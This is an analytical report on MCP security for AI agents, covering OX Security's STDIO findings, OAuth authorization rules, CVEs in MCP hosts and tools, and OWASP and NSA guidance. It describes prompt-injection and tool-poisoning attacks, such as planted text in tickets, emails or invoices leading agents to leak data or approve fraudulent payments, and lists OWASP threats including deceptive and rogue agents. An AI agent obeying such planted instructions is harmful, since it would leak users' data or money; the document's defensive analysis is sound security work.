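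The larger figures are much less reliable. OX Security's headline figure of 150 million counts downloads, which the company attributes to the MCP SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* mostly sides with OX but points out that automated systems inflate such counts by downloading the same package repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put SDK downloads at over 400 million a month by July, four times the level at the start of the year. On those numbers, 150 million is probably little more than a month's downloads in early 2026. The figure measures MCP's popularity and gives almost no indication of how many machines a stranger could take over.

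OX also reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and a total of "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances, but its announcement doesn't explain how it got from the first figure to the second. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* misreported the upper limit for all instances as more than 200,000 public servers. The smaller figures, such as the 915 copies of LangFlow and the six services, are the best supported. Smimite's *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* recommends OX's report but finds its technical result narrower than its headline suggests.

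OX stands to gain from the publicity because it sells software that checks code for security flaws, and in the same announcement it tells customers that its products now detect this use of STDIO. That is a reason to be more skeptical of its strong wording and large numbers than of the flaws themselves, since several of the affected vendors later patched them. Patch Day Alert knew of no confirmed attacks on real victims when it wrote about the flaws.

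### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic told OX that this was expected behavior and declined to change the design. According to ITPro, Anthropic said the behavior was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX says Anthropic also considered the way STDIO starts programs a secure default and left it to developers to remove or reject dangerous input. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO. TechTalks reports that LangChain and Microsoft also called the behavior intended, and attributes their position to a desire to keep MCP flexible by not restricting what developers can run.

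The point about permission is a fair answer for most coding assistants, where a user can refuse a change to the settings file. It doesn't apply to Windsurf, which didn't ask the user for permission, or to LangFlow, where the attacker doesn't change a file on the victim's machine. A permission prompt in LangFlow would go to the attacker, who has no reason to refuse.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* contains a better argument. A malicious local server can already run code because the user started it, and a malicious host already controls any server it starts. The maintainers therefore don't try to protect either from the other, and they warn that the transport "is not a sandbox". This reasoning is sound for two programs on one person's computer. In LangFlow's case, however, the danger comes from a third party who can choose which program the host starts, and the policy's summary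 of the STDIO boundary doesn't cover that threat.

The maintainers had dealt with one version of the problem before OX published. In the proposal *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, now final, Delimarsky (2025) acknowledged that the specification had no explicit rules for hosts that install a local server with one click. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, such a host must show the user the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and get explicit approval. Running the server in a sandbox is recommended but not required. Given these rules, Mohiuddin goes too far in asserting, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets internet standards, that the MCP specification includes no binding security requirements. But the rules on one-click installation only protect users from bad commands that somebody else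 wrote, so they don't help a web service whose users write the commands.

OX replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix the same hazard.

### Is it any different from installing a package?

Hirschberg (2026), co-founder of another security vendor, ARMO, accepts OX's findings about individual products in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* but rejects the claim of a systemic flaw. Hirschberg argues that if the flaw is a settings file with a field that becomes a command, most of the tools on a developer's machine have it. Jupyter, which data scientists use every day, has started programs from nearly identical files since about 2015. Packages from npm, the main library of JavaScript code, can run a command of their author's choosing when someone installs them. A project folder can contain a file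 that makes Visual Studio Code run a command when the user opens the folder, in one case without asking.

Hirschberg uses Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, to draw a useful distinction between running code by design and letting untrusted input reach the place where code is run. Git runs any script it finds in a certain folder, which is widely accepted. In 2024 researchers found that a malicious repository could write into that folder while a user was copying the repository, and it was widely agreed that this was a vulnerability. Penligent, also a security vendor, takes much the same view of MCP. It argues that a host has to start a program to communicate with a local server, and that the danger begins when a product accepts a raw command instead of using a fixed entry that its developers have reviewed.

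Hirschberg seems right that the bug was in LangFlow, which let strangers fill in the field. But the comparison with other tools is weaker evidence about responsibility, because behavior can be common and still unsafe. In late 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud used the install commands of npm, one of those tools, to spread through more than 795 packages and steal passwords and keys. Patch Day Alert calls the comparison "technically substantive and practically irrelevant", because the real question is whether designers bear some responsibility when they ship a risky default and then see product after product misuse it. It is consistent to hold both that LangFlow had the bug and that the SDK should have made it harder to write.

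Hirschberg concedes a good deal about agents. All these older tools rest on the assumption that a person looks at a settings file before a program acts on it. A coding agent can write such a file in seconds because of a sentence on a web page, and it can write the ones for npm or Visual Studio Code as easily as the one for MCP. Hirschberg concludes that every tool of this kind needs stronger checks and that a patch to one SDK won't solve the problem. (ARMO sells software that watches for suspicious behavior while programs run, which is among the measures Hirschberg recommends.)

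### What OX's fixes would stop, and what they would break

OX proposed that Anthropic put one of two restrictions into the official SDKs, and suggested a warning flag as a milder alternative. It described the restrictions as a single protocol-level change that would protect every product at once. They would change the SDKs rather than the protocol itself, and would reach only the products that update to the new version.

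A command allowlist is a list of the programs that the SDK may start. It would block `rm` and so prevent the crudest attacks. But many MCP servers start through `python` or `npx`, so a list that excluded those programs would stop legitimate servers from starting. Both can run arbitrary code if an attacker controls their arguments, and allowing more programs would widen this gap. OX demonstrated the problem by bypassing Flowise's allowlist, and called such filtering an insufficient defense.

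Manifest-only execution is stricter. The application keeps a fixed file, the manifest, that lists each approved server's name and complete command, including arguments. When a user asks for "weather", the application looks up the command, so nothing the user types becomes part of it. This would have stopped the attacks on LangFlow, Flowise, LiteLLM and Letta. It would have stopped the Windsurf attack only if the agent could not edit the manifest, because that attack relied on the agent editing such a file. It does not protect against a malicious later version of an approved package.

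A manifest makes things harder for anyone who wants to run a server that isn't on it. This includes developers testing a server they have just written and users of every product that lets people add their own tools, which is a large part of what MCP is for. Somebody also has to maintain the manifest. If the maintainers of MCP do it, they decide which servers everyone may use. If each application's developers do it, the people deciding what is safe are the ones who, by OX's own argument, can't be relied on to do so.

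The flag is the mildest of the three. The SDK would not start arbitrary commands unless the developer had added a setting such as `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that this would keep MCP useful while making the danger plain. It would also make risky code easy to search for. But the SDK receives only the text of a command, so it can't distinguish a `python myapp.py` written by the product's developer from one written by a stranger on the internet. OX's own sample code uses the flag with that same ordinary command. If every local server needs the flag, developers will probably paste it into every project and stop noticing it.

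Even so, Anthropic could have added the flag with little effort, and it might have helped in cases like Letta's, where the website didn't offer local servers but the code behind it still accepted them. LangFlow offers local servers on purpose, so it would presumably have switched the flag on.

Hirschberg prefers the approach of direnv, a tool that loads settings for a project folder. Direnv runs a settings file only after the user has approved its exact contents, and it requires new approval after any edit. Cursor adopted much the same rule in July 2025. The rule stops an agent from quietly adding a server on a user's laptop, but it is less suited to a shared web service, where a stranger could approve their own server. None of these measures prevents tool poisoning. Invariant's addition tool would have started from an approved command, responded as a valid MCP server and then sent the model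 its malicious description.

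## The case that hosts and server developers are responsible

Hirschberg argued that the bug was in LangFlow because LangFlow let strangers choose the command. MCP's maintainers reason similarly about security. ITPro reported that Anthropic's updated security policy makes developers responsible for securing their own code.

There is a good argument for this. A connection standard specifies the messages that two programs exchange. It can require every tool to have a description, but no rule about the form of a message can establish that its author is honest. HTTP has the same limit. It carries a bank's login page and a fraudster's copy of that page in the same way, and people expect browser makers and banks to deal with the fraud. With MCP, the host decides which text reaches the model and which tool calls go ahead, and the server's developer decides who may call the tools. The maintainers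 control neither program. On this view, the specification's statement that MCP cannot enforce its own security principles just describes what a written standard is. (The official SDKs are another matter, since the maintainers publish those themselves.)

Willison supported part of this position in April 2025, shortly after Invariant's first post. He argued that the vulnerabilities were not inherent to MCP, because they appear whenever a model has tools and reads untrusted text. Invariant's WhatsApp attack without a malicious server fits his argument, because the stranger's message would have reached the model just as easily through a connector the user had written.

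Willison therefore directed his advice at the people who build on MCP and use it. Hosts should show tool calls in full, without hidden scrollbars. Server developers should ask how much damage a malicious instruction could do, and users should watch for dangerous combinations of tools. He also suggested treating the specification's recommendation of human approval as a requirement. The maintainers hadn't made it one, perhaps because a strict rule would have excluded agents that work overnight with nobody watching.

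Embrace The Red describes more of a difference between MCP and earlier ways of connecting tools, because an MCP host discovers a server's tools while it is running. With a fixed set of tools, a developer can read every description before releasing the product. Willison's argument is therefore more convincing for text planted in messages and tickets than for poisoned tool descriptions, which a stranger can easily supply through MCP.

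### How a host gets permission to use a remote server

The maintainers have written much more precise rules for authorization than for tool descriptions. Supporting authorization is optional, as the critics complain, but a server that supports it must meet a long list of requirements. These requirements build on OAuth, the standard behind the web pages where users approve one app's access to their account with another.

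The MCP client inside the host requests access to data that the MCP server protects. A third program, the authorization server, checks who the user is and issues an access token, a piece of text that the client sends with every request. The Agentic AI Foundation compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer.

Suppose a user wants a coding assistant to read documents on a company's remote MCP server. Under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol, the sign-in goes roughly like this:

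1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find a document that names its authorization server. It may also state the permission required, such as `files:read`.
2. The client fetches that document, then a second one from the authorization server, which lists the web addresses for signing in and for obtaining tokens.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server with a client ID, or obtains one if it has none.
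4. The client invents a secret and opens the user's browser at the sign-in address. The request contains a fingerprint of the secret and the name of the MCP server that the token is for.
5. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
6. The client exchanges the code for a token and sends the secret along with it. A thief who had intercepted the code would not have the secret and so could not get the token.

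The token permits only the actions listed in its "scopes". An agent with only `files:read` can read documents but not change them. If it tries to change one, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user to grant it. Clients should follow the principle of least privilege and request only the scopes they need, though a token still works when a planted instruction prompts the agent to use it.

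### Why a server must reject other services' tokens

An MCP server must check that each token was meant for it, and it must not accept or pass on any other. For example, a company's calendar and payroll systems might both accept any token from the company's authorization server. If an employee connects an agent to the calendar's MCP server after an attacker has taken it over, the attacker receives the employee's token with every request and can present it to the payroll system. The payroll system can prevent this by rejecting tokens meant for other services.

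Some developers are tempted to skip this work by having their MCP server forward the client's token unchanged to the service behind it. The Model Context Protocol forbids this "token passthrough", and its security guidance explains why. The service may assume that somebody has already checked the token. Its logs may attribute requests to the wrong program, making a break-in harder to investigate. Anyone with a stolen token can also use the MCP server as a relay to take data out.

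In September 2026, WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, said that checks on a token's intended recipient were "still widely omitted". It isn't clear whether it meant omitted from products or from published guides. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol do test their own libraries. For example, the protocol's official blog reports that the Ruby SDK passed all of its conformance tests. But testing a library doesn't help if a server's developer leaves out the check.

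The same guidance describes how an MCP server can itself become a confused deputy when it acts as a proxy, giving agents access to a third-party service such as cloud storage. The service identifies the proxy by a single client ID, whichever host is calling. When a user first approves the proxy, the service leaves a cookie in the user's browser so that it doesn't have to ask for approval again.

An attacker registers a program with the proxy and gives their own website as the address where the proxy should send codes. They then send the user a link that starts a sign-in for this program. When the user clicks it, the storage provider finds the cookie, recognizes the proxy and skips the approval page. The proxy receives the provider's code and sends a code of its own to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can use the storage service through the proxy as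 if they were the user.

The proxy is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, but there is a reliable remedy because no language model is involved. The proxy must keep a record of which programs each user has approved, and it must show its own approval page before sending anyone to the storage provider. That page must name the program, the permissions and the address that will receive the code. A competent developer can implement all of this, but only the proxy's developer has the access to do it. This case is probably the clearest example for the maintainers' position.

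### How the authorization rules changed

MCP's first OAuth rules arrived in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release. In the example given in those rules, the MCP server also acted as its own authorization server, although developers could separate the two (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Developers who followed the example had to build a login system, which is easy to get wrong, even if they only wanted to offer a few tools.

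The June 2025 revision treated the MCP server as a program that only checks tokens. Delimarsky, writing on den.dev, counted this among the biggest changes and credited people from Microsoft, Okta and several other companies that work on sign-in systems. According to Descope, one of those companies, the revision also removed default sign-in addresses that clients had fallen back on. Clients now had to name the server each token was for, and servers had to reject tokens meant for other servers.

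In November 2025 the maintainers changed how clients identify themselves. Until then, a client new to an authorization server often registered on the spot, as the attacker does in the proxy attack. Under the new method, a client's ID is a web address where the authorization server can look up a description published by the client's developer. Auth0 (2026) also lists a way for an organization, rather than each employee, to decide which applications may connect, and support for asking the user for permissions in stages.

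The revision of July 28, 2026 deprecated on-the-spot registration, though it remains available for older systems. The Model Context Protocol also requires clients to keep the credentials from each authorization server separate. A client must now record which authorization server it is using before it opens the browser. If the reply identifies its sender, the client must check the sender against that record before it hands over the code. Otherwise a malicious authorization server might trick the client into sending it a code that came from a legitimate one.

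Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization and says that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. Tabata sees MCP authorization as an application of established OAuth practice. This helps the maintainers' case, since companies already employ people who know that practice. It also means that the maintainers could have written many of these rules before thousands of developers built servers without them.

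The July release of MCP requires OAuth 2.1 only for authorization servers, and a developer can still publish an MCP server with no authorization. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) overstated the requirement when it reported before the release that the new version "mandates OAuth 2.1". Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that a scan by the company Censys in late April found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet. That count does not distinguish services that restrict access from those that anyone can use.

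### What the 2026 revision left to developers

Kale, who builds agent systems that use MCP, thinks the July revision shifted enforcement from the protocol to the developers and the machines at each end, mainly by removing sessions. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now gives the client a "handle", a piece of text that identifies the cart. The client sends the handle back as an ordinary input to the next tool call.

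The model produces the inputs to tool calls, so the handle normally has to be in its context, which may also contain text written by strangers. Kale warns that planted text in a Jira ticket could expose a handle to an attacker, who could use it as a credential. The older session IDs could also be stolen, but they were sent in a header that the model didn't need to see.

The official guidance says that servers that use authorization must verify every request and must not accept a handle as proof of identity, and that they should tie each handle to the user who received it. If a server does this, a stolen handle is useless to anyone else. Kale's title is therefore accurate only for servers whose developers neglect the check. Even a careful server can't stop the user's own agent from misusing the user's cart if planted text leads it to do so, because the request comes from the right user.

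The internet company Akamai found several other risks in the new version, according to SC Media. Requests now repeat some of their contents in an HTTP header, so that network equipment can route them without reading the whole message. A request could get past a security filter that reads only the header if the header names a harmless tool and the server acts on a different name in the body. The specification defines an error for such mismatches, but a server has to compare the header and body to raise it. Attackers could also try to gain more privileges by adding false entries to a new field for extra information about a request, or use up the server's resources by starting one demanding, long-running task after another.

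Another addition, MCP Apps, lets a server send a small interactive web page that the host displays to the user. If an attacker gets a malicious script stored in such a page, the script can run when somebody opens the page, a problem web developers have had for decades. The host is supposed to confine the page to a sandbox. Kale notes that this prevents a full takeover, but the page still appears inside a program with access to source code and other servers, and the user may trust what the page displays.

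### Old mistakes in new software

Many of the serious flaws found in MCP software have nothing to do with models. MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers, includes a program that runs on the developer's machine and starts the server. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, explains that this program accepted requests without checking who had sent them, and a request could contain any command. A developer who visited a malicious website while Inspector was running could lose control of the machine, because a script on the website could send such a request through the browser.

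The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Anthropic fixed it by requiring a secret token by default and rejecting requests from unfamiliar websites. Lumelsky praised this approach and contrasted it with projects that put a warning in their documentation and assume users will read it. A missing login check is an ordinary mistake, which fits the maintainers' position. But this one was in Anthropic's own tool, which developers would run if they followed the official quickstart guide. Anthropic's fix was also a safer default, which is what OX later wanted for STDIO.

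A second flaw affected mcp-remote, a program that lets hosts connect to remote servers when the hosts can only start local ones. During sign-in, the remote server can supply the web address that the user's browser should open. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) shows that on Windows, mcp-remote passed this address to a widely used package called `open`, which inserted it into a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. PowerShell runs any command inside `$( )`, so a malicious server could take over the user's computer by putting a command in the address. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity, and the program's main maintainer fixed it promptly.

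Other hosts had similar problems. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* traces flaws in Cherry Studio and Google's Gemini CLI to the same weakness in `open`. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) describes using a malicious server to take over computers that connected to it through Gemini CLI and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The number of affected hosts raises the question of whether the protocol contributed. An app that uses OAuth in the traditional way usually connects to a few sign-in services that its developer chose in advance, while an MCP host may get the sign-in address from a server it has never contacted before. JFrog's code listing also shows that the official TypeScript SDK built the address and passed it on, even when it began with `file:` and pointed to a program on the user's disk. A check in the SDK would have blocked that version of the attack in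 every product that used the code, but it would not have been enough, because JFrog could also run a program with an address that began with `http:`. The dependable fix was to stop inserting untrusted text into a PowerShell command, and that was a job for the developers of `open` and of the hosts that relied on it.

The same question came up in October 2026 over server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. This is dangerous when the server can reach internal systems that the attacker can't. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Mohiuddin found the flaw in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five fixed it. In Google's server, which connects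 agents to databases, one crafted input could redirect requests to internal systems (CVE-2026-14540).

In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural, so teams that shared no code would all produce it. He now considers this confirmed. The prediction came true, but it probably would have even without a structural problem. Request forgery is so common on the web that OWASP gave it a separate entry in its 2021 Top Ten, so a researcher who looks for it in thousands of new web services is likely to find some. JPMorgan's case looks especially ordinary. Its server had two tools for fetching documents, one that checked addresses against an approved list and one that fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers.

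Mohiuddin is more convincing about the consequences. An MCP tool takes its address from a model, and anyone who can plant text in the model's context may be able to choose that address. A developer who thinks of the agent as a trusted colleague may not see why the address needs checking.

### OpenCode and the limits of a threat model

OX objected to the maintainers leaving security to developers because developers are not security engineers. Developers may also leave it to somebody else. The developers of OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent, understood the problem but did not consider it their responsibility.

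The security company Pillar Security found nearly the same flaw in OpenCode more than a year after JFrog published its findings on mcp-remote. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026) explains that OpenCode used an old version of the `open` package. The package's developers had fixed the problem in version 11 after somebody reported it in 2023, but OpenCode had not updated. The attacker's command would run when a developer on Windows started signing in to a malicious remote server, but not if they only added the server. The attack worked with an ordinary HTTPS address, so checking for one would not have stopped it.

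Pillar reported the flaw privately on August 29. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, released a fix on September 28 and described the change as a cleanup of the code that opens the browser. Neither that description nor the release notes mentioned security. Anomaly also did not request a CVE number, so the programs companies use to find outdated software can't flag the affected versions. Pillar, which proposed a severity score of 9.8, asked the company to reconsider. Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026). Pillar made the flaw public on October 19.

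The exclusion in Anomaly's threat model makes sense for local servers, which can cause harm without a bug in the host. But a user who connects to a remote server has agreed to use its tools, not to let its owner run commands on their laptop. An attacker could also take over a trustworthy server after the user has added it, or buy its web address after the owner lets it lapse.

MCP's security guidance treats malicious remote servers as a threat. It describes how they can supply dangerous addresses during sign-in and recommends that clients check those addresses. The maintainers therefore left hosts to guard against this danger, and Anomaly in effect left it to users, who could not have known that signing in was dangerous. Anomaly fixed the code within a month of Pillar's report. Its silence about the flaw was probably the worse failure, because anyone who hadn't updated had no reason to hurry.

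Claude Code's threat model has a similar gap. When a user opens a project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it, and the project's settings can include commands that start local MCP servers. According to a reply to Immersive Labs' report, quoted in its *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, the prompt's threat model excludes malicious changes to a project the user has already trusted. A user who switches to a stranger's proposed version of the code could therefore start the stranger's server without seeing a new warning. Cursor had treated a similar problem in its settings as a vulnerability and fixed it.

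## OWASP and government guidance: list the threats and apply known controls

OpenCode's developers had a threat model, but it excluded the malicious servers that Pillar Security used against their product. Many security practitioners think gaps like this are the main problem with agents. They want developers to work out what an attacker could do in the case of each agent, and then apply controls that security teams have used for decades.

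OWASP has published much of the best-known guidance of this kind. Six government agencies from five countries gave similar advice in April 2026, and the NSA followed with its document on MCP in May.

### Seventeen threats and six questions

OWASP's volunteers released a list of fifteen threats to agents in February 2025. The December version, *Agentic AI* (2025), adds two: abuse of protocols such as MCP and compromise of the supply chain.

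OWASP describes threat modeling as looking at a system the way an attacker would. Developers describe what they are building, work out how it could fail or be attacked, choose defenses, and check whether those defenses are enough. Security teams have formal methods for this, such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that Microsoft engineers devised in the 1990s. OWASP instead has developers answer six yes-or-no questions about the agent, and each "yes" leads to a group of threats. It chose not to follow any one formal method, partly because it thinks such methods can put off newcomers.

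| Question about the agent | Threat | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work out its own steps? | Intent breaking and goal manipulation | Planted text or data changes the goal the agent pursues |
| | Misaligned and deceptive behaviors | The agent takes harmful or forbidden actions to reach its goal, sometimes with no attacker involved |
| | Repudiation and untraceability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did or why |
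| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false information that the agent stores and later uses |
| | Cascading hallucinations | A model's false statement spreads through memory, tools or other agents |
| Does it act through tools? | Tool misuse | An attacker gets the agent to do harm with tools it is allowed to use |
| | Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions |
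| | Resource overload | An attacker exhausts the agent's computing power, memory or paid services |
| | Unexpected code execution | An attacker gets the agent to write or run malicious code |
| | Insecure protocol abuse | An attacker exploits weak checks in protocols such as MCP |
| | Supply chain compromise | A model, library, tool or prompt template from elsewhere is malicious or outdated |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing | An attacker poses as a user or an agent |
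| Does it need people in order to work? | Overwhelming the human reviewer | An attacker floods reviewers until they approve things carelessly |
| | Human manipulation | An attacker uses the agent to mislead a user who trusts it |
| Does it depend on other agents? | Communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents |
| | Human attacks on multi-agent systems | An attacker exploits the way agents delegate to and trust each other |
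| | Rogue agents | A malicious or compromised agent works inside the system |

The questions about steps and tools rule out very little, because a program for which both answers were no would hardly count as an agent. Nine of the seventeen threats therefore apply to nearly every agent. Two other questions can mislead a developer who takes them literally. A system that never checks who is calling does not "rely on authentication", so its developer would skip identity spoofing, even though the system can't resist that attack. The developer of an agent that runs without human oversight could skip the threats to human reviewers, although having no reviewer is hardly safer. An experienced security engineer would notice these problems, but OWASP also wanted to help newcomers, who might not.

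### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares each with the company's orders and pays it through the bank. Anyone can email an invoice, so a fraudster can put text into the model's context. OWASP gives a threat model for a similar agent that handles employees' expense claims, and most of it applies to this agent too.

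The agent plans its own steps, so planted text may change them. In OWASP's example, instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to put speed ahead of security and approve large payments without verifying them. OWASP recommends checking the agent's plans against its assigned goal. More simply, the company can use ordinary code to compare the invoice with the order and refuse the payment if they differ, so that the model can't skip the check. OWASP also describes an attacker who gets an agent to remove fraudulent transactions from the logs, and it recommends logs that nobody can alter.

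If the agent has a memory, the fraudster can keep submitting slightly altered fraudulent invoices until the agent, which flagged the first few, starts approving them as normal. OWASP recommends recording where each memory came from and accepting long-term memories only from trusted sources. Suppliers' bank details should probably be kept in a database that the agent can read but not change, rather than in its memory.

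An attacker can also exploit the agent's tools. An invoice might lead the agent to export customer records and email them to the attacker. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives a very similar example. An agent that pays suppliers doesn't need a tool for exporting customer records, and it may not need one for sending email, so the company can leave both out. For the payment tool, which the agent does need, OWASP recommends that a user approve each financial action and that the company limit how often the agent can call the tool.

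The agent also has to sign in to the bank. OWASP describes an attacker who gets an agent to switch from a restricted role to an administrator role. The company can reduce this risk by giving the agent its own identity and a short-lived credential that permits payments up to a set amount and doesn't let the agent change its role.

Having a clerk approve payments is a useful safeguard, but attackers can target the clerk too. In OWASP's example, planted text makes the agent send thousands of low-priority requests, and the tired reviewers approve a large fraudulent payment along with the rest. OWASP suggests automating low-risk approvals and capping the number of requests. In another OWASP scenario, the agent shows the user the attacker's bank details in place of the supplier's, and the user makes the transfer. Having the approval screen take those details from the supplier database instead of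 the agent's summary would help.

Finally, the company may use a second agent to reconcile its accounts. An attacker could manipulate the messages between the agents so that the second one produces false reports that hide the missing money. OWASP recommends authenticating these messages, but if an attacker has tricked the first agent, its messages would still pass authentication. The second agent should also check the bank's statement.

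Most of these attacks end with a payment to the wrong account. If the payment software accepts only accounts on an approved list that the agent can't edit, it will block those payments even when the model has been fooled, so how the fraudster reached the model matters much less. A developer can think of this control without knowing anything new about language models. Somebody still has to check new suppliers before adding them to the list, and an approved supplier can still overcharge.

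### The agentic Top 10 and "least agency"

OWASP followed the list of seventeen threats with a shorter one, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on December 10, 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with contributing to it. The ten entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

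These entries cover most of the threats on the longer list. The shorter list in effect combines privilege compromise and identity spoofing into one entry, and it broadens cascading hallucinations to cascading failures of any kind. It drops the separate entries for resource overload and untraceability.

The new list also introduced the principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, summarizes as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Auth0 presents it as a step beyond least privilege, which limits what a program can access but not how independently it acts.

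Under least privilege, the invoice agent's credential might allow only payments of up to $5,000 to approved suppliers. Two companies could give that same credential to quite different agents. One agent pays every matching invoice overnight, while the other handles one invoice at a time and waits for a clerk's approval before each payment. If a fraudster fools the first agent, it may make dozens of bad payments before anyone checks.

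This principle is not entirely new, because OWASP's older list for language models already included too much autonomy as a cause of excessive agency. It is also harder to apply than least privilege, because software can check whether a credential covers a certain account, but there is no agreed way to measure autonomy. Developers can set some limits directly, such as a maximum number of steps or a daily spending cap. Beyond that, they have to judge which decisions to leave to the model. An anonymous reference page, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*, criticizes OWASP for introducing the principle without guidance on how to implement it.

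### How OWASP ranked the risks of 2026

OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), this list now covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that take actions. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. The project's leaders also looked at what had gone wrong in practice for the edition that OWASP (2026) released on August 3.

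They collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs. Software classifiers then sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of people who work on these systems.

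| Risk | Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 8 | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 |

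Excessive agency is OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. It rose from sixth place to third because both the vote and the incidents supported a higher ranking. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that expert judgment and the record "agree most clearly" on this risk. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that the spread of agents explains the rise. Most applications were chat windows or single-step tools when OWASP first made the list, but by 2026 agents with memory, file access and permission to act had become normal, so the same excess access now does more damage.

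Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

That may be part of the reason, but there are other possible ones. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products, and Invariant's attack through GitHub's server didn't exploit one. Victims may also fail to notice an attack. And if planted text leads an agent with too many permissions to leak customer records, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under prompt injection, excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure. This ambiguity affects the whole ranking, including the rise of excessive agency. The data are better than none, but the number of reports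 is a poor measure of how often each kind of attack succeeds or how much harm it does.

By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top based on incidents, and it finished seventh. Invicti thinks many teams still picture a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window. An agent may use the wrong answer in its next tool call, even without an attacker.

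The document's main advice is that developers should assume someone will fool the model and build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks", instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the community had at first assumed prompt injection was like SQL injection, which programmers could largely avoid with enough care. He now considers that assumption false.

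### The NSA's advice on MCP

The NSA applied the same approach to MCP alone. It considers the protocol's security "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". MCP's maintainers say something similar, but unlike them, the NSA counts this dependence as a shortcoming.

Besides optional authorization, the NSA criticizes how the protocol handles access tokens. The specification doesn't require developers to make tokens expire, replace them regularly or provide a way to cancel them, so a stolen token may work for a long time. The agency also objects that users often don't learn of changes to a server they have approved. Logging is left to developers, and many record little or nothing. The NSA also worries about how quickly people can set up a server and then reuse it. A developer might release a weather server with no restrictions, and someone might later adapt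 it to handle sensitive data about the people or equipment at a location.

Some of the NSA's details are unreliable. It claims that MCP reverses the usual pattern in which clients request data from servers, but in an ordinary tool call, such as the weather example, the client sends the request and the server answers it. It also attributes the GitHub leak to "malicious or compromised tools", although Invariant used GitHub's own server, which worked as designed. Its objection about linking sessions to identities predates the July revision, which removed sessions. These problems have little effect on the recommendations, which are mostly standard practice.

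The NSA suggests sending outgoing connections through a proxy that allows only specified addresses. Among the attacks demonstrated in 2025, this would have stopped Zenity's attack through Jira, which required the agent to visit the attacker's website, but not the GitHub or Supabase leaks, in which the data left through the service the agent was supposed to use.

The agency also recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data and keeping the groups apart, which looks more useful. An agent that reads issues from strangers would have no access to private repositories, and one that handles support tickets could not read the table of access tokens. As with narrower GitHub tokens, the drawback is that one agent can no longer combine information from several places.

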